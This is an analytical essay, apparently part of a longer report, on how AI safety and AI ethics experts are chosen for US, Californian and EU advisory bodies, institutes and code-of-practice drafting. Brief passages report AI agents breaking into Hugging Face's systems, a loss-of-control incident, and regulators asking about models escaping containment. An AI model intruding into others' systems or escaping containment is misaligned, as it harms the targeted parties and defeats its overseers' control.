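NAIAC's count of five ethics members is the most debatable figure in the table. The five are Miriam Vogel of EqualAI, who chaired the committee; the philosopher David Danks; Susan Gonzales of AIandYou; Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society; and the law professor Frank Pasquale. A more generous count would reach ten by adding a trade union technologist, the head of a charity that helps people claim benefits, and three professors who have worked on fairness or on government use of algorithms. Among the company members,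 two ran firms that sell tools for checking AI systems, and several others led ethics or responsible AI work at large companies. So NAIAC had more ethics expertise than the table suggests.

The homeland security board is easier to classify. Its five ethics and civil rights members were Rumman Chowdhury, who had sat on Britain's ethics board until it closed; Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology; Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution; and Damon Hewitt and Maya Wiley, who each headed a civil rights organisation. Wiley said that any board on the responsible use of AI in infrastructure needed a civil rights perspective. The company members were more powerful, and included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. AI customers and infrastructure operators also had seats, held by people such as the heads of Delta Air Lines and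 Occidental Petroleum.

A board with "safety and security" in its title had five members from the ethics side and no independent safety researcher. This counts against the idea that the language of safety automatically excludes ethics. One explanation is the board's task, which was to help power grids, pipelines, transport and internet providers use AI and to prevent disruption. Failures in such services affect people unequally, so a civil rights lawyer's expertise is relevant.

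The zeros in the safety column mislead in a different way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Anthropic's Jack Clark sat on NAIAC. People from the safety community had reached federal committees, but in seats held by companies, whereas ethics specialists mostly came from universities and non-profits. This matters when a company is both a source of expertise and the object of the advice. Amodei could explain how a frontier model fails, but he would also be subject to any rules the board recommended.

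PCAST in 2026 has no members from the AI safety or AI ethics communities. The members listed by ExecutiveGov are founders, chief executives and investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The exception is John Martinis, a physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work that led to quantum computing. *Trump's New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires* (Mervis, 2026) notes that two-thirds of Biden's 30 advisers had belonged to the National Academies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, who are now on PCAST, previously served on the homeland security board.

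The comparison is slightly unfair to PCAST, because its members must also advise on subjects such as nuclear power and quantum computing, and Trump can appoint up to eleven more. But he has since commissioned a report from the council on the risks of AI. The current members, who are industrialists and a physicist, will write it unless he appoints others first.

### How a committee disappears

An official who dislikes a committee's advice can close the committee. The Trump administration abolished about 160 advisory committees in 2025, roughly 15% of the total, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Almost a third of the closures went against the recommendation of the agencies the committees advised. Earlier administrations since 1997 had closed an average of 39 committees a year and opened 47, while the Trump administration opened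 six. In August 2026, Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* cited a count in *Nature* of more than 100 closures among science committees alone. A patient who served on a long COVID committee learned by email that it had ended "effective immediately". She was the sort of experience-based expert whom Collins and Evans wanted in technical discussions.

The cuts extended to panels on table grapes, lithium batteries and astrophysics, so AI cannot explain them. Their effect on AI advice depended on how each body had been set up. On Trump's first day in office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the existing members of many of its committees, and Trump revoked the executive order that the AI board was based on. Biden's secretary had been free to assemble the board quickly, without the Act's procedures, but the same freedom let the next administration drop it.

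NAIAC has survived, at least on paper. An agency cannot usually abolish a committee that Congress created, but it can stop convening it. The committee had been productive. NAIAC (2024) listed two annual reports, the first with 24 recommended actions, and work on civil rights and policing by a subcommittee on law enforcement. In January 2025, as FedScoop reported, the members voted for ten priorities to offer the incoming president and presented them as a way to advance American leadership and competitiveness. They were evidently trying to make their advice relevant to him. The first members' terms ran out that year. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that supports the committee, has a web page titled *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)*. The page, updated in July 2026, lists no meetings, and the names of current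 members are available only by email request.

The duty of balance does not help here, because it governs who sits on a committee, not whether it ever meets. The Act may even slow recovery. Glen Staszewski, a law professor at Michigan State University, told Bloomberg Law that the Act's requirements for new committees would probably hinder a future president who wanted to restore those Trump had ended.

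### The dispute over Paul Christiano

Staff at a safety institute are not expected to represent a balance of viewpoints. The 2024 argument over Paul Christiano was about whether belonging to a movement should disqualify someone from such a post.

Christiano, who had already advised Britain's taskforce, was in line for a senior job at the new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign. Its sources said Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had ordered the appointment herself and that the agency had rushed it through without telling employees. Staff reportedly feared that Christiano's links to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity.

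VentureBeat attributed this to "at least two" unnamed people with direct knowledge. Public employees who criticise the head of their own department have good reason to stay anonymous, but two sources cannot show whether the complaint came from a handful of scientists or from most of the agency. The reported objection was to Christiano's associations, and nobody published a letter, a list of signatories or a specific example of bad judgement on his part.

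Three months earlier, members of both parties on the House science committee had made a better-documented complaint about procedure. They wrote to NIST to criticise its lack of transparency about research grants for the institute. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received money from effective altruist funders. An open competition for the grants would have answered the complaint regardless of who won.

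The main argument for Christiano was that he was one of the few people who had done this kind of work before. He had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train it to produce the kind those people prefer. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, where he started a programme to test companies' frontier models from the outside. That programme later became the independent evaluator METR. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers that Biden's order had given the institute.

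Kaushik also understood the scientists' worry. NIST's reputation depends on careful measurement, and he described tests for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models" as uncharted territory. This is the more serious version of the objection, because it concerns evidence and would apply to anyone running the tests, effective altruist or not. He thought Raimondo should reconsider the appointment if it led the agency's best people to leave.

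Raimondo went ahead and in April named Christiano head of AI safety, to design and run tests of frontier models, mainly for capabilities relevant to national security. At the same time, she named Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, as a senior adviser, and Mark Latonero, who had worked on technology and human rights, as head of international engagement. The institute therefore began with people from both communities, though the safety researcher ran the testing. Nobody is publicly known to have resigned over Christiano's appointment.

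Two years later, in April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as the institute's director. While he was still joining, the department replaced him with Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, according to Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon after refusing it unrestricted use of its technology. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a *Washington Post* report that officials removed Burns after the White House realised where he had worked. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

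Both stories rely heavily on anonymous sources, and in both the objection was to a person's associations. Christiano got the job because the secretary wanted him. The White House apparently did not want Burns, so he lost his. Neither outcome is strong evidence of which man knew more. A recent job at a company whose models the institute tests is a real conflict of interest, but a rule on shareholdings and recusal could have dealt with it and would have applied equally to someone from Google or Meta.

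### Money from foundations and companies

It takes years to become an expert whom a government might appoint, and in AI safety philanthropists have paid for much of that time. The largest of these funders, Coefficient Giving, grew out of effective altruism and was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

Congressional fellowships are funders' most direct route to officials. A foundation pays an intermediary to recruit specialists and cover their salaries while they work in a legislator's office or an agency. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that these fellows were turning Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and towards licensing rules that might favour established companies. Open Philanthropy's main donor,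 Dustin Moskovitz, had also been an early investor in Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not exist to advance any particular policy.

Both accounts could be true. Horizon would not need to tell a fellow to prioritise catastrophic risk if the fellow had spent years in a field where most people already did. But congressional offices have little money for technical staff, and members choose whether to take a fellow and whether to listen to one. Technology companies had seen the same opportunity, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped to pay for a separate group of AI fellows in Congress through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

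Foundations also pay for research that officials later use. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, a non-profit safety laboratory. Redwood was one of two outside investigators that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The grant is worth more than three years of funding for the US government's own testing institute, which receives $10 million a year.

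Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that new AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Stan concludes from this that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with those companies' share prices. Researchers can depend on the industry's success in this way without being dishonest.

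Ethics research has a similar problem. In 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation, the main public funder of basic research in the United States, each committed up to $10 million to a joint programme on fairness in AI. The foundation stated that Amazon would have no role in choosing which proposals won. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* that the arrangement still gave Amazon the legitimacy of a public programme while the company helped set the terms of research on its own industry. Excluding Amazon from the selection process does not answer this objection, because the company could still shape the research if the call for proposals favoured problems that engineers could fix within a product over questions about whether the product should be sold at all.

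In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla examined computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those who worked on AI ethics had taken funding from large technology companies. Such funding does not show that anyone changed a result. Google's break with Timnit Gebru is stronger evidence of what a company may do when ethics research concerns its main business, because that dispute was about a particular paper.

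The sums are not directly comparable, since the grants cover different years and purposes. Companies also spend far more on safety research in their own laboratories than these grants suggest. AI safety relies heavily on a few donors who share its view of the problem, so a government that consults several safety groups may be hearing from one funder's grantees. Ethics researchers draw on a somewhat wider range of universities, foundations and companies. A rule requiring advisers to disclose major philanthropic grants as well as shares would reveal both kinds of dependence.

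David Sacks, the investor whom Trump named as co-chair of PCAST, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. In November 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Sacks called this "regulatory capture" too, according to Axios.

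The charge has some economic logic. A large company can spread the cost of compliance over far more revenue than a small one, and its staff may be the only people with enough experience to advise on the rules. But the charge is a poor fit for a proposal that exempts small developers and lets the government stop the largest from training a model, because Anthropic would be among the first companies restrained. The worry that companies will write their own rules also applies at least as well to PCAST, where twelve of the thirteen members come from companies.

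### Dropping "safety" and "fairness" together

In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the vocabulary of both AI safety and AI ethics, which contradicts the assumption behind their dispute that a loss for one community is a gain for the other.

The institute had a consortium of about 200 companies, universities and other organisations that helped it develop ways of measuring AI. Each member signed a research agreement. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members a new version, removing "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it wanted them to contribute. NIST had encouraged work on discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth in the old agreement, but in the new one it asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

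Bias thus stayed on the list with a different meaning. An ethics researcher would test whether a model treats a woman's job application worse than a man's. The administration mainly cared whether models had absorbed progressive opinions. Both can be measured, and a model could pass either test and fail the other. Star and Griesemer might have called "bias" a boundary object if the two groups had been cooperating, but here the administration had taken over the word.

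In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", and that the centre would evaluate and improve American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. Its consortium dropped the word "safety" from its name in May 2026. According to The National, NIST said that the new name reflected wider goals, including innovation and adoption, and that the change would help carry out Trump's AI action plan, which also called for a revision of NIST's risk management framework. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reported that the group would keep some of its earlier work and was looking for new members.

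In the most recent change, Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as described in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Bostrom made the term famous as a warning, but the office's stated purpose is to advance the technology.

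The institute's official priorities are better evidence than its name, which can change without the work changing. In March, NIST (2026) listed five priorities for the institute: spreading the use of AI through the American economy, winning foreign support for American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The list includes neither fairness nor loss of control. Yet the institute still tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release, which was Christiano's job in 2024.

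Ethics research therefore lost more than safety research did. Much of the testing that safety researchers wanted from the government could continue as "security", because a model that helps people write malware threatens the state as well as the public. Work on discrimination could not be renamed in this way. The removal of Burns suggests that the government kept more of the safety community's subject matter than of its people, which fits the expectation that a body may take up a group's ideas without appointing its members. These events give weaker support to the idea that safety researchers displaced ethics researchers in Washington, since the administration that dropped fairness was hostile to both groups.

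### The federal institute at the end of 2026

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official said his appointment was always temporary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, also became acting director, and the department expected to name a permanent one within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The institute had also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Its $10 million is about an eighth of what the British institute spends in a year.

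Control was moving to the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior staff would go there to work under Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute. Two former officials, again anonymous, told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

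Some critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the institute more money and attention. Britain's institute also moved closer to its head of government in 2026, and within months the prime minister was reading its warnings to MPs. But the British institute had a director and continued to publish research. Outsiders could therefore compare what it told the prime minister with what it had found, whereas an American official can ignore an unpublished test result without anyone knowing.

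The institute also has a rival source of advice. Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its best-known leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, reported that Clayton's task force had 120 days to analyse the risks and opportunities of AI. As in Britain, an intelligence chief has gained a central role in advice on AI. Clayton came to the subject as an official, though, and is not a member of either research community.

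### California's advisers

Governor Gavin Newsom has chosen outside experts on frontier AI twice. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group whose report preceded SB 53. On 23 September 2026 he named four people to advise on a new executive order, as *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) reported:

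- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment;
- Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and had argued for a broad meaning of "safety";
- Rob Reich, the former senior adviser to the federal institute;
- Jason Goldman, a former product leader at Google and Twitter who now sits on the board of the Center for Shared AI Prosperity.

Under the rule used for the federal committees, the four advisers count as one safety researcher, two members from ethics and one other, with no company executive. Four people are too few for meaningful percentages. Even so, the list is striking because the remit is about as close to the safety community's concerns as any a government has written. The advisers are to consider whether independent inspectors should work inside frontier AI companies, whether developers must build an emergency shutdown (the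 "kill switch"), and whether the state's definition of a critical safety incident should cover loss of control, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The appointments are evidence against the expectation that a narrow remit drives out people who study rights and social effects. They also show that such people can contribute to work on frontier models by addressing questions of legitimate power. An engineer can test whether a shutdown command works, but somebody also has to decide who may give it, what evidence they need, and how a company or its customers can appeal. Nelson welcomed the order for addressing "not whether to govern AI, but how", and singled out independent verification, auditing and compulsory transparency, which ethics researchers had sought for years to deal with biased systems.

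The order set the panel's main subjects before Newsom announced its members, and discrimination is not among them. A panel drawn from both communities may well give better advice on how to control a rogue model, but it would have to go beyond its remit to advise on a hiring system that discriminates against women.

Goldman, Nelson and Reich had all worked for the federal government, Goldman as the first White House chief digital officer and Nelson as acting head of its science office. People like them keep their expertise when the president changes, and a state government can hire them. California can make their recommendations law for companies that do business there, but it has no access to the classified intelligence that a federal tester can use to judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

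## How ethical principles become technical rules: European Union expert groups

California turned a panel's advice into a statute in about a year, while the European Union took six years and used several groups of experts. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps to enforce them, appointed a group to write ethics guidelines for AI. The binding AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Other experts then wrote detailed rules for the most capable models, and since June 2026 a scientific panel has advised the officials who enforce them. Over that time, loss of control went from a footnote to a compulsory subject, while discrimination became largely optional in the rules for those models.

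### The High-Level Expert Group

In its call for applications, the European Commission planned for an expert group of up to 30 members and said their advice would not bind it. It then chose 52 from about 500 applicants, according to VentureBeat's *European Commission names 52 experts to its AI advisory board*. They included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; Luciano Floridi, who joined the board of Britain's ethics centre later that year; and Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz.

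In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Google, Nokia and Airbus. Including trade associations brought the total to 26, half the group. Only four members were specialists in ethics, and none was an academic specialist in data protection. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, told them that the group was too dominated by industry. The software company SAP, for instance, had its own AI expert in the group, belonged to a trade association with a seat, and had the group's chair on its supervisory board.

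Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, later defended the selection in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022). He wrote that 23 of the final 50 members came from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public bodies. The group also had to recommend policies and investments, so the Commission wanted companies of different sizes from different sectors. That is a good reason to consult many companies about investment, but a weaker reason to let them negotiate ethical limits on their own products. The selection rules were also stricter for academics. People who applied in a personal capacity had to be free of conflicts of interest, whereas representatives of organisations were judged on competence, experience and seniority.

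The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed limits on autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI. By Metzinger's account, industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. Under the published guidelines, developers should weigh "tensions" between principles and document the trade-offs.

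The change affected the substance as well as the tone. Someone who weighs trade-offs assumes that an acceptable balance exists, but Metzinger (2019) wrote in slides for an event at the European Parliament that in some situations no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

Metzinger lost another argument, this time to fellow ethicists. He and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that become independent of people or develop consciousness. He conceded that these outcomes were very unlikely but did not want the group to ignore them. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Virginia Dignum, who works on AI ethics, threatened to leave if the section stayed. The group cut it to a footnote saying that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic. Olle Häggström, who had helped draft material for the guidelines, agreed with Metzinger that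 the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks "has been destroyed" (Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

In Gieryn's terms, this was exclusion by ethics researchers. Four years later British ministers favoured the safety community, so neither community is always stronger.

Most of this account comes from Metzinger and Pachl, who had lost the arguments they described. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, declined to answer Pachl's claim that she had got the red lines removed. When the group finished in 2020, she praised its "great strides" (DIGITALEUROPE (2020)). In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy, but he still thought the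 guidelines were the best in the world. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, he and another member, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained that the Commission had ignored its own experts in its 2020 policy paper on AI.

### What reached the AI Act

The guidelines had seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The AI Act's preamble repeats all seven as non-binding principles. Several also became legal duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Makers of these systems must, for example, check training data for bias and design the systems so that a person can oversee them. But environmental well-being remains mostly a matter for voluntary codes.

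The red lines did better than Metzinger might have expected in 2019.

| Proposed red line | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Research on autonomous weapons | The Act does not apply to military AI. |
| Citizen scoring | The Act bans scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. |
| Identification by face recognition | The Act bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions, and treats most other remote identification as high-risk. |
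| AI systems that hide what they are | The Act allows chatbots, but people must know they are dealing with a machine. |

The ban on scoring has the clearest link to the group. In June 2019, two months after publishing the guidelines, the group called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals in its second report. It did so even though Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of a trade association, was jointly responsible with Pachl for drafting the report. The group was not solely responsible for the ban, because rights organisations and members of the European Parliament also campaigned for bans. The Commission's 2021 proposal banned scoring only by or for public authorities, but the final law also covers companies.

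### Who gained from writing insurance guidelines

General principles also had to become guidance for particular industries. *Solving AI ethics?* (Gamerdinger and Willers, 2025) follows this process in insurance, using interviews and internal documents.

Insurance is a hard case for the principle of fairness. An insurer might use a model that sets higher prices for drivers in a district where many immigrants live, because claims there are higher. The insurer may consider the price fair because it matches the expected cost, while a discrimination lawyer may object that careful drivers are paying more because of who their neighbours are. A guideline that merely calls for "fairness" does not settle the dispute. Settling it requires understanding both how insurers set prices and why the lawyer objects.

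Gamerdinger and Willers found that the EU's arrangements gave power to a professional group with a recognised claim to both technical and ethical knowledge, a combination they call hybrid expertise. Its members "solved" AI ethics for the industry and strengthened their own position within it. Metzinger had warned of "ethics washing", in which companies or politicians use an ethical debate to delay regulation. Gamerdinger and Willers instead describe "instrumentalization from below", in which the experts themselves used ethics to advance their profession.

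The guidelines may still have been good, because people with hybrid expertise could be both the best drafters and the main beneficiaries. Insurance is also unusual in having long-established professions that measure risk, so the result might not hold in recruitment or policing. But the study is a caution for anyone who wants to bridge AI safety and AI ethics, because few people can work in both fields and an official who depends on them has few others to check their advice.

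### Choosing the authors of the code of practice

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model falls into this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, and gives a company a straightforward way to show that it complies with the law.

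In July 2024 the Commission's AI Office invited independent experts to apply to chair the drafting. It appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs across four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered assessing, technically reducing and governing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for expertise, experience and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for gender and geographic diversity. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* reported that three members of the European Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

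Several drafters came from the AI safety community. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised Britain's taskforce, chaired the group on technical measures, and one of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped set up the British institute. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, was a vice-chair of the governance group. Other drafters had different backgrounds. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the governance group, is a former member of the European Parliament, and Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the group that worked on the list of risks, had presented research on bias in predictive policing at FAccT.

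Hundreds of people from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The AI Office received 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs from the start. According to the European Commission (2025), the chairs announced extra workshops for civil society only with the third draft. By then, they had made the change that rights groups opposed most.

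### Large-scale discrimination, draft by draft

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists six risks that every signatory would have to treat as systemic: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The chairs also asked readers which criteria should decide whether a risk is systemic.

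The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in December 2024, lists five risks, because it merges automated AI research into loss of human oversight. It still includes discrimination and describes it in more detail. For example, many organisations might use the same model for important automated decisions, or software developers might build on a biased model and pass its bias to their customers.

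The drafters now also had criteria for systemic risk. Such a risk should be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The drafters also considered how fast the harm would spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a developer could assess it. Discrimination met some of these criteria easily, since developers can measure bias and a popular model reaches millions of people. But the drafters attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its tendencies rather than its abilities, so it was a poor fit for the capabilities requirement.

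In March 2025 the drafters of the GPAI Code of Practice moved discrimination to an optional list of risks in an appendix. The European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology quotes their explanation in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). They accepted that the risks on the list were serious, but thought them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as those on data protection and online platforms.

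The chairs also relied on the Act's definition of systemic risk. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference site run by the Future of Life Institute, they explained that the definition centres on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had assumed that the duties would apply to only about five to 15 companies. On this reading, a bias also found in older and smaller models is not a systemic risk, however much harm it does.

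CDT had three main objections to this reading:

- The Act's preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when it gives examples of systemic risks.
- The Act treats a model's reach, as well as its capabilities, as a source of risk. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that the Act's lead negotiators made a similar point in a public letter.
- Bias can grow with capability. CDT cites research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers.

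The wording of the definition favours the drafters, because "specific to" is hard to read as "made worse by". CDT's research on dialect shows that some bias worsens as models grow, not that only the most advanced models have it. But the preamble is good evidence that legislators wanted discrimination included, and the negotiators' letter supports this. Keeping discrimination on the list would also have been legally defensible.

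CDT has the stronger case on the other laws. Most private companies do not have to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights. The system's maker must reduce the risks it can address through design, but often cannot change the underlying model. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The drafters' case weakened further in 2026, when the EU postponed the high-risk duties on which their argument partly relied.

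For each compulsory risk, a company must define an unacceptable level, and outside assessors examine its work. The assessors do not have to check whether the company left anything out, so they may never look at discrimination, which is on the optional list. A joint letter from civil society organisations (CDT, 2025) added that if a developer had not selected a risk, it could refuse to give information about that risk to firms that build on its model.

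The final code came out on 10 July 2025. The aims of its safety and security chapter include a high level of protection for fundamental rights (European Commission (2025)). Companies must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is an example of the other risks they should consider, but they must assess it fully only if they conclude that it is systemic in their own model.

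The same 13 people, including safety researchers, led all three drafts, and two of those drafts made assessing discrimination compulsory. A change in membership therefore cannot explain why the requirement was removed. The drafters may have adopted a stricter reading of the law, given way to companies, or both. Tech Policy Press suspects corporate pressure, and developers did have better access to the chairs, but that does not show why they dropped the requirement. The dispute fits the expectation that mixed groups agree on general statements and split over specific tests, since all three drafts kept the promise to protect fundamental rights.

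### The scientific panel and the advisory forum

The AI Act provides for two bodies of outside advisers, a scientific panel and an advisory forum, and the European Commission appointed both on 1 June 2026. According to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel concentrates on general-purpose models and the forum covers the whole Act, including technical standards.

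The University of Hamburg (2026) reported that more than 1,000 people applied for the panel's 60 places. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and expertise in fields such as model evaluation, risk assessment or cyberattacks (European Commission, *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel*, 2025). The panel must have at least one member from each EU country and each of the EU's close European partners, but no more than three from any country.

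The rule on independence is much stricter than it was in 2018. Panel members may not work for, or have a contract with, a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and they must declare any interests that might affect their judgement, including relevant facts about close family (European Commission (2025)). It is less clear how the rule applies to someone who works for a non-profit evaluator, which may test a company's models under an agreement with that company even if the panel member has no personal contract.

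The European Commission lists members by name and nationality, not by field, but their careers roughly indicate their fields. Many are computer scientists, and ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers (ELLIS (2026)). People from AI safety organisations are prominent. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Adam Gleave co-founded the safety laboratory FAR.AI. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, has long worked on catastrophic risk. Fewer members come from ethics and law. They include Judith Simon, a professor of ethics in information technology, Raja Chatila, a roboticist who has worked on ethics for many years, and Michèle Finck, a law professor.

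Some people have advised the EU at several stages. Chatila and the computer scientist Fredrik Heintz sat on the High-Level Expert Group, and Charlotte Stix, another panel member, used to coordinate it. Four of the code's drafters are also on the panel: Anderljung, Bengio, Matthias Samwald and the law professor Céline Castets-Renard. They know the code well, but they will also advise on risks that they helped to include or leave out.

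The forum has 174 appointed members, chosen from more than 700 applications. Two EU agencies, including the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and three standards organisations have permanent seats. The standards organisations' committees have their own entry rules. Companies can join the forum, and the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests.

| | Scientific panel | Advisory forum |
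|---|---|---|
| Appointed members | 60 individuals | 174 stakeholders |
| Company staff | Not if the company provides AI | Yes |
| Subject | Mainly general-purpose models | The whole Act |
| Formal powers | Raises alerts and asks for information about a model | Gives opinions when the Commission or member states' AI Board asks |

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with its reasons and the relevant facts, if a majority of members suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission can then demand documents, test the model or require the company to act (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026)). If a third of its members (20 people) agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

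The panel's early work has been mainly on safety. It held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and AI that speeds up its own development. Its members then contributed questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic, including a request for every case where a model had escaped containment. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel discussed evaluations, cyber risk, weapons, loss of control, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks" (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

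The forum had a slower start. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a seat, complained that the Commission took nine months after applications closed to choose the members. The forum therefore missed the debates in early 2026 about guidance on banned and high-risk systems (ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026)). ECNL also objected that only 36 members, about a fifth, represent registered non-profits. That figure is a rough guide to the balance of interests, because universities may also count as non-commercial and trade associations can register as non-profits.

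The split between "scientific" and "stakeholder" seats does not exactly match the split between AI safety and AI ethics, because the criteria for the panel allow "socio-technical" knowledge, which is how someone like Simon can qualify. The split matters more for those whose expertise comes from helping people harmed by AI. A campaigner who has handled hundreds of wrongful benefit decisions would usually enter as a stakeholder representing an interest, while someone who tests models at a safety non-profit can enter as an independent scientist. Collins and Evans would object that both have relevant experience. Citizens without recognised expertise in AI do not qualify for either body, which supports the argument in *From Technocracy to Democracy* (Unver, 2026) that ethics-based governance under the Act needs wider public participation.

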